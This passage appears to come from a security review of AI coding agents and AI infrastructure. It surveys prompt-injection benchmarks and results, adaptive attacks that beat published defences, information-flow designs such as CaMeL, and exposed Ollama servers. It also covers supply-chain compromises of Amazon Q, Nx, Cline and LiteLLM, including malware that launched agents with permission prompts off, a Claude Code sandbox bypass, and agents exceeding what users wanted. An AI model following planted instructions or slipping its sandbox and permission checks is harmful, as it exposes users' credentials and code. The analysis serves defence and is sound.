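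MCP tools have a similar weakness. A tool's description becomes part of the prompt, so a malicious server can hide instructions there. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists several tests of this, including MCPTox, which has 1,312 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. It also cites a study of 847 scenarios in which agents connected through MCP were 23% to 41% more susceptible than agents without it.

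A non-malicious MCP server can also be dangerous if it passes text from the agent to a sensitive function without checking it. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), attacks on undefended agents through such servers succeeded in 57% of trials. Describing the specific weakness to the agent cut this to 6.7%, having the agent reconsider its tool calls cut it to 2.2%, and doing both cut it to 0.04%.

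### Results in system cards

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's cards include success rates for prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

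By June, Anthropic was reporting higher success rates for attacks on coding tasks. Digital Applied (2026) gives rates of 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, from adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic may have made the test harder between Opus 4.6 and 4.8, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that Opus became less resistant. Scores within one system card are much easier to compare than scores from different cards.

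Later models seem to have improved. Claude Opus 5, released in July, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

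OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes training GPT-5.2-Codex to resist prompt injection and running the agent in a sandbox. When Schmotz and colleagues tested that model in Codex, it carried out 42.7% of the plainly harmful instructions. Evidently the model was still quite vulnerable after this training, at least to injections through skills.

The same model can be far more vulnerable to prompt injection when coding than when browsing. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 attacks on multi-step browser tasks worked, but poisoned skills in a coding test succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban attributes the difference to companies training their models hardest against browser attacks, because those get the most attention. Another likely reason is that agents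 are supposed to follow the instructions in a skill but only read the content of a web page.

Saban calculates that zero successful attacks in 140 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.8% for Opus 4.6, which had zero in 200, assuming the attempts were independent.

Real-world prompt injection attacks are often weaker than laboratory ones. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes replaying 43 real attacks from GitHub against five models, with simulated tools and one response per attack from each model. The attacks failed against four of the models, but some of these failures are weak evidence of resistance because Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases. Against the fifth model, which was small and fast, the attacks succeeded about one time in five. Small models are a natural choice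 for an agent that sorts every new bug report, and strangers can write those reports.

### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo, released in 2024, was the standard test for some time. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack, with more than 900 combinations of a user task and an attacker task. The software checks the result directly, for example whether the agent sent an email, instead of using another model to judge it.

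AgentDojo contains no programming tasks. *AgentBouncer* (2026) argues that AgentDojo can't show whether a defence interferes with real software work, because its tasks are short and its tools are often simulated. The AgentBouncer experiments combine risky code with real bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-bench Verified set.

According to *PI-Hunter* (2026), a newer test called AgentDyn extends AgentDojo with shopping, daily life and GitHub scenarios. These add 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases, 180 of them on GitHub. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates its test cases, so a developer can't prepare for a known list.

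### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date. It usually consists of attacks that worked on the models available when it was compiled, and developers can train or adjust their defences until those attacks stop working. But real attackers can look at the new defence and try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences tried to keep the model focused on trusted text, one by marking the text and the other by repeating the user's request. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but adapted attacks succeeded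 more than 95% of the time.

In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had always failed.

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power and knows how the defence works. That assumption is fairer for popular coding agents than for a company's private system. Someone who plants text in a public bug report can't watch how a stranger's agent responds, but they can practise on their own copy of Claude Code or Codex.

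Attackers also do better against complete products when they adapt their attacks. In *IterInject* (2026), fixed attacks on Claude Code fully achieved one of nine goals, while attacks revised in response to the agent's behaviour achieved five. None of the five involved a lasting change to the user's files, which suggests that Claude Code's protections still limited the damage.

Fixed tests can also exaggerate the danger. Saban points out that a study's headline figure is often its highest, which usually comes from the weakest model tested, and that many of those models have since been retired. The 84% for Cursor is from mid-2025. A misleadingly low score on an old test is still more dangerous than an exaggerated one, because a company might rely on a defence that nobody has seriously tried to break.

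### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers can also simply try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% success rate, an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is about the same after 1,000 attempts. A model that refuses nine times in ten, as in Fogel's illustration, has about a 65% chance of complying at least once in ten attempts. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the rate per attempt, as seems likely, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success.

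The formula usually overestimates the danger, because attempts are rarely independent. An instruction that a model has refused once is likely to fail again, while another may work nearly every time. Suppose the average success rate is 1% per attempt, but half of the scenarios have a rate of 2% and the other half can't be attacked at all. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker will have succeeded in about 43% of scenarios, not the 63% given by the formula, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

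Schmotz and colleagues measured single attempts and groups of five, varying the skill, the position of the instruction and the user's task. The table compares their results for the plainly harmful instructions with the formula's predictions.

| Model | One attempt | Five attempts, if independent | Five attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 94% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 96% | 63.9% |
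| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 64% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 58% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 36% | 19.4% |

The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different sets of instructions and different judges. Still, the formula's predictions are too high for every model, and for Opus 4.5 the extra attempts made almost no difference. In the graphical interface test of Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% after 200, though eight would have been enough if the attempts were independent.

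In practice, the chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. It may fall because a defender notices the early failures and blocks the attacker, or rise because the attacker learns from each failure.

An attacker can also repeat an attack by planting the same text in many projects, so that each attempt has a different victim. If all the victims use the same model, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. The attacker's chance of getting nothing is then higher than the formula gives, but an instruction that works may work on many developers at once.

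### Designs that limit what untrusted text can change

Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes it less likely to follow them, but it is very hard to prove that it never will. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It recommends controlling the flow of information in the software around the model instead.

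CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this with two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. One model receives the request but never the notes, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads and summarises the notes, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security policies before each tool call.

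A malicious sentence in the notes could still distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that emails the notes to a stranger, because the first model has already written the program.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and that an agent using it completed about as many tasks as one without it. In tests on AgentDyn cited by *AutoDojo*, however, agents using CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. No attacks succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security for agents that did none of their work. *AutoDojo* adds that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks.

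The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, a second summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the second included it in its message to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

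The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers had already built an attack that worked against separately protected agents, so the 0.2% is not reassuring. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

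These designs are harder to apply to coding agents, because the user's request often doesn't contain enough information to plan the work. An agent asked to fix a reported bug has to read the report before it can decide which files to open, and what it finds there determines the next step. The designs are even harder to apply to skills, as Schmotz and colleagues point out, because the agent has to take instructions from a source other than the user.

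Some researchers are therefore trying to control information at the point where a coding agent runs its commands. *Flowsh* (2026), for example, proposes a command shell for agents that tracks the flow of information. Such a shell could let an agent read a stranger's bug report and revise its plan, but then stop it from sending private files over the network. An attacker could still mislead the agent about the bug, but would find it much harder to steal anything.

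## Attacks and exposure in deployed systems

Experimenters choose their targets and count every attempt, but nobody does this for the whole internet, so evidence about deployed systems comes from several kinds of sources. Internet scans are used to count the servers that strangers can reach. Researchers sometimes break into a live service and publish how they did it. Criminal attacks usually become public only when a victim, a security company or a government agency reports them. Neither a large number of reachable servers nor a researcher's successful break-in shows that criminals have attacked those systems.

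### Scans of exposed servers

Some owners open their Ollama servers to the internet even though Ollama has no password, perhaps to use a model from another computer. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys find these servers by contacting internet addresses and recording the replies.

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. For *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne and Censys mapped Ollama servers worldwide and found 175,000, nearly a third of them in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. For *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack searched Shodan in April 2026 and found only about 25,000. A month later, the security company Cyera put the number at more than 300,000, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

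Much of the gap between the first two figures probably comes from how long each count ran. The SentinelOne project used 293 days of scan data, so it would include a server that ran for a week and then disappeared. It might also count a home server several times if the internet provider kept changing the server's address. A Shodan search is closer to a snapshot, so the lower figure is a better guide to how many servers an attacker could reach on a given day, although Shodan doesn't find every server.

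Claims of rapid growth have a similar problem. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports a 22-fold increase from the 1,139 servers Cisco Talos found in September 2025 to the April figure. But Malware Patrol counted more than 14,000 in an undated scan, probably from mid-2025 judging by the software versions it lists. Cisco Talos must have missed most of the exposed servers, so the real increase was probably much smaller.

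The April scan found about 7,600 of the servers in the European Union, including 3,550 in Germany. insecurestack also queried a sample of 254 servers in nine EU countries to find out which models they had and which were running. It used only its own machines to test the functions that change a server, because altering someone else's server could be a crime.

Nearly all exposed Ollama servers must lack a password, because Ollama has no password feature of its own and an owner who wants one has to put another program in front of it. LiteLLM has passwords, but Wiz found nearly a tenth of public LiteLLM servers open to anyone. Trend Micro says only that many exposed Chroma database servers are accessible without credentials.

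SC Media also reports that 48% of the exposed Ollama servers supported tool calling, which it describes as allowing code execution. That description overstates the danger, because Ollama only returns tool calls as text and doesn't carry them out. The danger is greater if the owner has connected an agent to the server, because a stranger who replaced the model could send tool calls to that agent.

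### Why an open port is not proof of a flaw

An open port shows only that a program at that address accepts connections. To take over the machine, an attacker also needs a flaw in that version of the program, a way to reach the flawed function, and an exploit that works on that system. Some of the servers are decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers.

*Vulnerable Ollama instances*, a FuzzingLabs study, found that most exposed servers did not have either of two known flaws. Of 1,000 exposed servers, 26 had the first flaw and 74 had the second. The study then estimated that about 4,000 servers worldwide had the first flaw and 14,800 had the second. Those estimates imply totals of roughly 154,000 and 200,000 exposed servers, so at least one of them is wrong. The percentages from the sample are more useful.

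Newer flaws can affect a much larger share of servers, because owners are slow to update. Only about 7% of the 4,400 servers in Malware Patrol's sample ran the latest stable version. Cyera's figure of 300,000 is the number of exposed servers, whether or not they had the memory leak it discovered. Many probably did when Cyera announced it.

A server with no known flaws can still be open to misuse. Anyone who can connect to an exposed Ollama server can run its models at the owner's expense or make it download new ones. According to the blog HackingPassion, attackers resell access to such servers at half price and use them for spam and phishing. A personal blog is weak evidence for how common this is, but misusing an exposed server requires no skill.

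### How researchers reached OpenAI's code

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code repositories through a public web forum. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains how the researchers did it.

OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, a popular forum program, and lets people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The team thought control of the forum might lead to control of those accounts. Discourse itself was a hard target, so on 23 July they looked at the other software it used. Discourse passed HEIC images, a format iPhones use, to a program called ImageMagick, which decoded them with a library called libheif. Anyone who could upload an image could therefore send data of their choice to libheif.

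The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of Discourse's container and asked it to look for security problems in the libheif library. It found that the container's copy of libheif lacked some fixes. libheif's developers had changed the vulnerable code a year earlier without describing the change as a security fix, and Debian, the version of Linux in the container, had not added it to its own copy. Without that change, a malicious image could make libheif write outside the memory reserved for it. By the morning of 25 July, the researchers could run code on the forum's server and had administrative access.

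The remaining flaw was in OpenAI's sign-in system. When someone logged in to the forum, OpenAI issued a token, a temporary credential confirming who they were. According to OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), these tokens carried far more permissions than a forum needed. Anyone who controlled the forum could use them to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in, including OpenAI employees. Some employees had connected Codex to GitHub, so the researchers could use Codex to reach the company's private code.

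To prove this without reading anything sensitive, the team had an employee's Codex open a harmless pull request in OpenAI's main internal repository. They then told OpenAI and stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC, roughly two hours after they began accessing employees' accounts. OpenAI's review found limited read access to private commits and information about repositories. It didn't confirm any access to Slack messages, although the team could have reached them through an account connected to Slack.

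The team had submitted its first report several hours before entering the employees' accounts. It could have stopped there and left OpenAI to check the rest. The pull request made the danger much harder to dispute, but it required taking over the account of someone who had not agreed to the test. OpenAI paid $6,500 for the sign-in flaw and pointed out that its reward programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. In November, OpenAI hired Hacktron to test how its systems connect to other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

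OpenAI fixed its part about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had a fix ready within two days and began running its image processing in a sandbox. The Hacktron team has since found libheif in software from Slack, Meta and GitHub, so similar attacks may be possible elsewhere.

The researchers reached the internal repositories less than 72 hours after the first discovery. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) presents this as a sign of how quickly AI is making sophisticated hacking easier. The case partly supports that claim, because reviewing an image library for missing patches is slow work for a person. But the 72 hours exclude much of the preparation. The team had already studied Discourse and spent months researching AI companies, and the researchers themselves guessed that a forum could lead to employees' accounts.

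Codex mattered in the chain because it already had access to the code, so whoever controlled an employee's account could use that access. No step relied on a bug in Codex itself. A Pwn2Own entry could not have shown this kind of attack, because contestants attack a single product on ZDI's equipment and have no access to a live company's accounts.

### Poisoned coding tools before LiteLLM

Criminals have mostly reached developers through the packages and extensions they install. In July 2025 someone added malicious code to Amazon Q, a coding agent extension for Visual Studio Code. The code instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon released it to customers in an official update. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker got in through a GitHub token with too many permissions in the extension's build system. A syntax error stopped the malicious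 code from running.

A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The Nx developers traced the attack to an automated script that put a pull request's title into a shell command. This let an outsider run code and steal the token used to publish Nx. The handling of branch names in Codex had the same type of flaw.

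The Nx malware searched for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q on the computer, it started them with their permission prompts turned off and told them to search for valuable files too. It then published what it had collected on the victims' GitHub accounts, where anyone could read it. The malware was already running with the user's privileges and used the agents as search tools, so it didn't need them to have any bugs.

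Prompt injection appears to have played a part in an attack on Cline, another coding agent, in February 2026. Cline's developers used Claude to sort bug reports automatically. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could make Claude run commands, and that an attacker could use this to reach the tokens for publishing Cline. Eight days after Khan made the flaw public, someone used a stolen token to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The damage was small, but an attacker with the same access could have installed software that steals passwords.

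### The attack on LiteLLM's packages

The best-documented criminal attack on AI infrastructure took place on 24 March 2026, when a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages.

Before attacking LiteLLM, the group compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, on 19 March, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). It then spread a worm through npm and compromised tools from the security company Checkmarx. BerriAI ran Trivy in LiteLLM's automated build process, and VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that BerriAI traced the attack to this scan. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) also considered Trivy the likely origin in an advisory the next day.

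A security scanner is an effective place to hide such an attack because few people suspect it and it runs inside the build system, where a company often keeps the credentials for releasing its software. With BerriAI's publishing token, the attackers could release packages under LiteLLM's name without changing its public source code.

The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC. Thirteen minutes later the attackers released 1.82.8, which added a file that Python reads every time it starts. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI Package* explains that the malware could therefore run whenever any Python program on the computer started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

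This also led to the attack's discovery. According to Integrity360, the malware accidentally started more and more copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the research company FutureSearch. Integrity360 reports that FutureSearch staff identified the problem at 11:48. PyPI blocked the packages at 13:38, about three hours after the first one appeared, according to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*. If the attackers had tested their second version more carefully, the packages might have stayed up much longer.

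The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and files where developers often keep API keys. It also installed a backdoor that could download more programs, and it could spread through Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Because removing the package would not have been enough, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* passes on advice to replace every credential the malware could have reached and, in many cases, to rebuild the affected machines.

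The number of people the attack affected is hard to estimate. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, or about 400,000 in an average three hours. But many of those downloads come from automated systems that fetch the same package repeatedly, and projects that specify an older version would not have received the malicious ones. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the group attacked another Python package, telnyx, in the same campaign.

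### Flaws that attackers have exploited

Other attackers broke into LiteLLM through its bugs. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It says it adds entries "based on evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025), a much stronger standard than a severity score.

CISA added three LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue in 2026. The first, added in May, was the SQL injection flaw in the code that checks virtual keys. Attackers had begun exploiting it within days of its publication, according to *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026). The second, added in June, let anyone with a valid key run commands on the gateway (The Hacker News, 2026). BerriAI had fixed both in version 1.83.7 in April, so companies that updated promptly were less exposed to them. CISA added the third flaw on 2 September.

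Particle.news' *CISA Adds LiteLLM Command‑Injection Flaw to Known Exploited Vulnerabilities List* notes that the company Horizon3.ai had combined the June flaw with a bug in Starlette, the web framework on which LiteLLM is built. Researchers demonstrated that combination, and CISA's June listing doesn't show that criminals used it. CISA added a Starlette flaw to the catalogue in September, on the same day as the third LiteLLM flaw, which makes criminal use of the pair more plausible but doesn't prove it.

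Langflow, a program for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen, appeared twice that summer on CISA's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) covers the July addition. The flaw added in August could let someone without an account run code by combining several of Langflow's functions, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA's September additions, listed in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), included a flaw in Kestra, which automates data and software tasks. Attackers were already using that flaw to control servers and mine cryptocurrency.

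FireCompass (2026) found that the ten flaws CISA added in the week of that batch mostly concerned logins and permissions rather than memory errors. The STAR Labs chains against LiteLLM also relied on missing permission checks, so contests and criminal attacks on gateways involve similar kinds of bugs. The main difference is timing, because contestants need bugs that still work on the latest version, while criminals can look for servers whose owners haven't updated.

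The AI tools in these announcements are gateways and programs for building applications. None of the announcements mentions Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. This fits how people use the products. An attacker can scan the internet for LiteLLM servers and try the same exploit on all of them, whereas exploiting a flaw in a coding agent usually requires a developer to open the right project.

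### How attackers get in

The criminal cases have very little in common with the longer exploit chains from the contests.

| Case | How the attackers got in | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A token with too many permissions | Malicious instructions in an official release, which failed to run |
| Nx, August 2025 | A pull request title that ran as a command, then a stolen publishing token | Theft of developers' credentials |
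| Cline, February 2026 | A stolen publishing token, apparently after prompt injection | An unwanted AI agent on users' computers |
| LiteLLM packages, March 2026 | A poisoned security scanner, then a stolen publishing token | Theft of credentials and a backdoor |
| LiteLLM servers, from April 2026 | A published flaw that BerriAI had already fixed | Access to the gateway's database |
| Exposed Ollama servers | No password | Use of the owner's models and hardware |

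None of these attackers is known to have used a memory error or an undisclosed flaw in a coding agent. A stolen publishing token is more useful than either for a mass attack, because the victims' computers then download and run the malware. The attackers may still have been skilled. TeamPCP compromised several organisations in under two weeks and used access to one to attack the next, which took more planning than many software exploits do.

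Still, the public record probably makes simple attacks look more dominant than they are. A poisoned package reaches thousands of computers, so someone is likely to notice it. An attacker who used a new Codex flaw against one company might leave almost no trace, because Codex runs commands under the developer's account and the activity looks like ordinary work. Victims who discovered that a key had been stolen might never learn which program leaked it.

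CISA's catalogue lists only flaws with CVE numbers, so it can't include a server with no password, and it will usually miss a prompt injection attack that used the agent's normal permissions. A listing also doesn't show how many victims there were. The absence of coding agents from the announcements is therefore decent evidence that attackers aren't widely exploiting the agents' known flaws, but it is weak evidence about targeted attacks.

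The companies that run the models could fill part of this gap. Planted instructions only work if they reach the model, so Anthropic and OpenAI receive many of these attacks in the prompts their coding agents send. Where their privacy rules allow, the companies could search those prompts for known attack text and publish how often it appears and how often the model follows it.

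## Fixes, sandboxes and permissions

Criminals exploited LiteLLM flaws that BerriAI had already fixed, so security depends on how quickly users install fixes as well as how quickly vendors write them. Sandboxes, permission prompts and credential limits are meant to reduce the damage from flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

### How long fixes take

Published fix times for coding agents and their sandboxes range from less than a day to more than three months. OpenAI took 13 days to stop Codex from starting programs named in a project's settings (Mill and Vanunu, 2025, *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*) and 28 days to fix the list of harmless commands (Fogel, 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5*).

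Sources disagree about when the branch-name flaw in the cloud version of Codex was fully fixed. Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens* says BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, the first fix came a week later and the last fixes came on 30 January 2026, 45 days after the report. Other accounts put the full fix on 5 February, after 51 days, but Hackread says OpenAI rated the flaw's severity that day.

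Zero Day Initiative reported Compass Security's bug from the Berlin contest to OpenAI on 2 June 2026 and published its advisory 100 days later. Zero Day Initiative gives the same dates for Ikotas Labs' git filter bug.

Security advisories also give timelines for fixes to sandboxes and related tools. Daytona, which hosts sandboxes, fixed a leak of customers' credentials on the day it received the report, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026). Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker's MCP plugin that let a malicious container image run code as root on the host. ZDI published the advisory after 35 days, when Docker had an update ready.

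| Flaw | Date of report | What ended the interval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona, leaked credentials | 9 April 2026 | Fix on all of Daytona's servers | 0 |
| Codex, project settings | 7 August 2025 | Fixed version | 13 |
| Codex, list of harmless commands | 7 January 2026 | Fixed version | 28 |
| Docker MCP plugin | 20 May 2026 | Advisory, with an update available | 35 |
| Codex, branch names | 16 December 2025 | Last fix | 45 or 51 |
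| Codex, JavaScript sandbox | 24 February 2026 | Publication without a fix | 63 |
| Codex, two Berlin bugs | 2 June 2026 | Advisory, with an update available | 100 |

These numbers don't give a fair ranking of vendors, because the intervals end with different events. The intervals for the Berlin bugs end at publication. Fogel didn't publish his findings until 20 July, so the same measure would give 194 days for his flaw instead of 28. OpenAI may have fixed the Berlin bugs long before September, but ZDI's advisories don't date the fixes.

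The starting points differ too. ZDI counts from 2 June, although the Berlin contest ended on 16 May. Daytona could also protect every customer at once by updating its own servers, as OpenAI could for the cloud version of Codex, but a fix for the command-line version of Codex protects only people who install it.

The researcher Aonan Guan reported a way around Claude Code's network limits on 3 April 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Anthropic says it had released a fix three days earlier. The flaw had been in the product since 20 October 2025, so users were exposed for 162 days before the fix. Guan complained that Anthropic gave the flaw no CVE number and left it out of the release notes.

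The time from the first release containing a flaw to when the user installs the fix is a better measure of danger, but few reports give enough information to calculate it. This time can be longer than it looks if the first fix is incomplete. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Engine, the program that runs Docker's containers, that came from an incomplete fix for a flaw disclosed in July 2024. Some customers who had updated promptly remained exposed for about 20 months.

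Averages of published fix times also leave out reports that vendors don't accept as vulnerabilities, such as Zero Day Initiative's report of the Codex JavaScript flaw and Pillar Security's report of the Docker escape. This makes vendors look faster than they are.

### AI-assisted bug finding

Language models have made it more dangerous to delay getting a published fix to users. STAR Labs used Claude to study BerriAI's patches, and Hacktron used Claude to find a fix that Debian had never added to its copy of libheif. In both cases, the fix helped researchers exploit software that was still vulnerable.

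Anthropic left a gap of this kind when it fixed the flaw that Guan later reported. The fix appeared in a public code repository on 27 March, four days before Claude Code included it. An attacker who had a model examine every change to that repository could have noticed the flaw and exploited it in the meantime. BerriAI's private registry reduces this risk for the companies that use it.

Vendors can use the same models to search their code before releasing it, including code that outsiders can't see, and one repair protects everyone who updates. Anthropic had already found Guan's bug itself, although it hasn't said whether a model helped.

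How users get their updates probably determines whether better bug finding helps attackers or defenders more. It should help defenders of cloud services and of programs that update automatically. It may help attackers more where owners update slowly, as they do with Ollama, because every published fix gives attackers another way into old versions. More bug reports also mean more work for maintainers, who have to sort real flaws from the false positives that the Berlin teams complained about.

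### Permission prompts and automatic review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

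Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one prompt asked them to approve a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when that prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more others.

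Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the model missed, so having them also check everything it approves would add a lot of work for very little protection.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the difference is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

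Auto mode does worse when the danger is less obvious. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode might be less safe for someone who already reads every permission prompt carefully.

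The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. As a result, an attacker can't reach the reviewer directly by planting text on a web page, but the reviewer sometimes can't determine where a piece of information came from, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Claude still succeeded just 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. Automatic review made a much bigger difference in Codex, where it reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

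Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to auto mode. Nasr and colleagues' experiments suggest that attackers who adapted their methods would do better. OpenAI has also updated its automatic review since the test.

According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and nearly half of command-line users have set rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any program. Pwn2Own excludes modes that bypass permissions, so it leaves out a common way of using these products.

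Even a careful user can approve a command that is part of an attack. Docker points out that in the attack on Cursor using shell built-in commands, the approval prompt was accurate and the approved command was harmless in itself.

Vendors nevertheless keep adding confirmation prompts as fixes. Docker responded to a flaw in its AI assistant by making it ask for confirmation before it runs tools, according to SecurityWeek. This gives an attentive user a chance to stop an attack, but Anthropic's figures suggest that many users will click yes. Docker also blocked the route by which the assistant could leak data, which is a more dependable fix.

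### Operating-system sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox works even if the user approves everything, but only for the programs inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. Codex's sandbox has a similar limit, and Cursor's did not stop extensions outside it from running programs that the agent had altered.

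Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default write only inside the project folder but can read almost anything on the computer. According to Anthropic, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it. A company can change this setting, and should if it relies on the sandbox.

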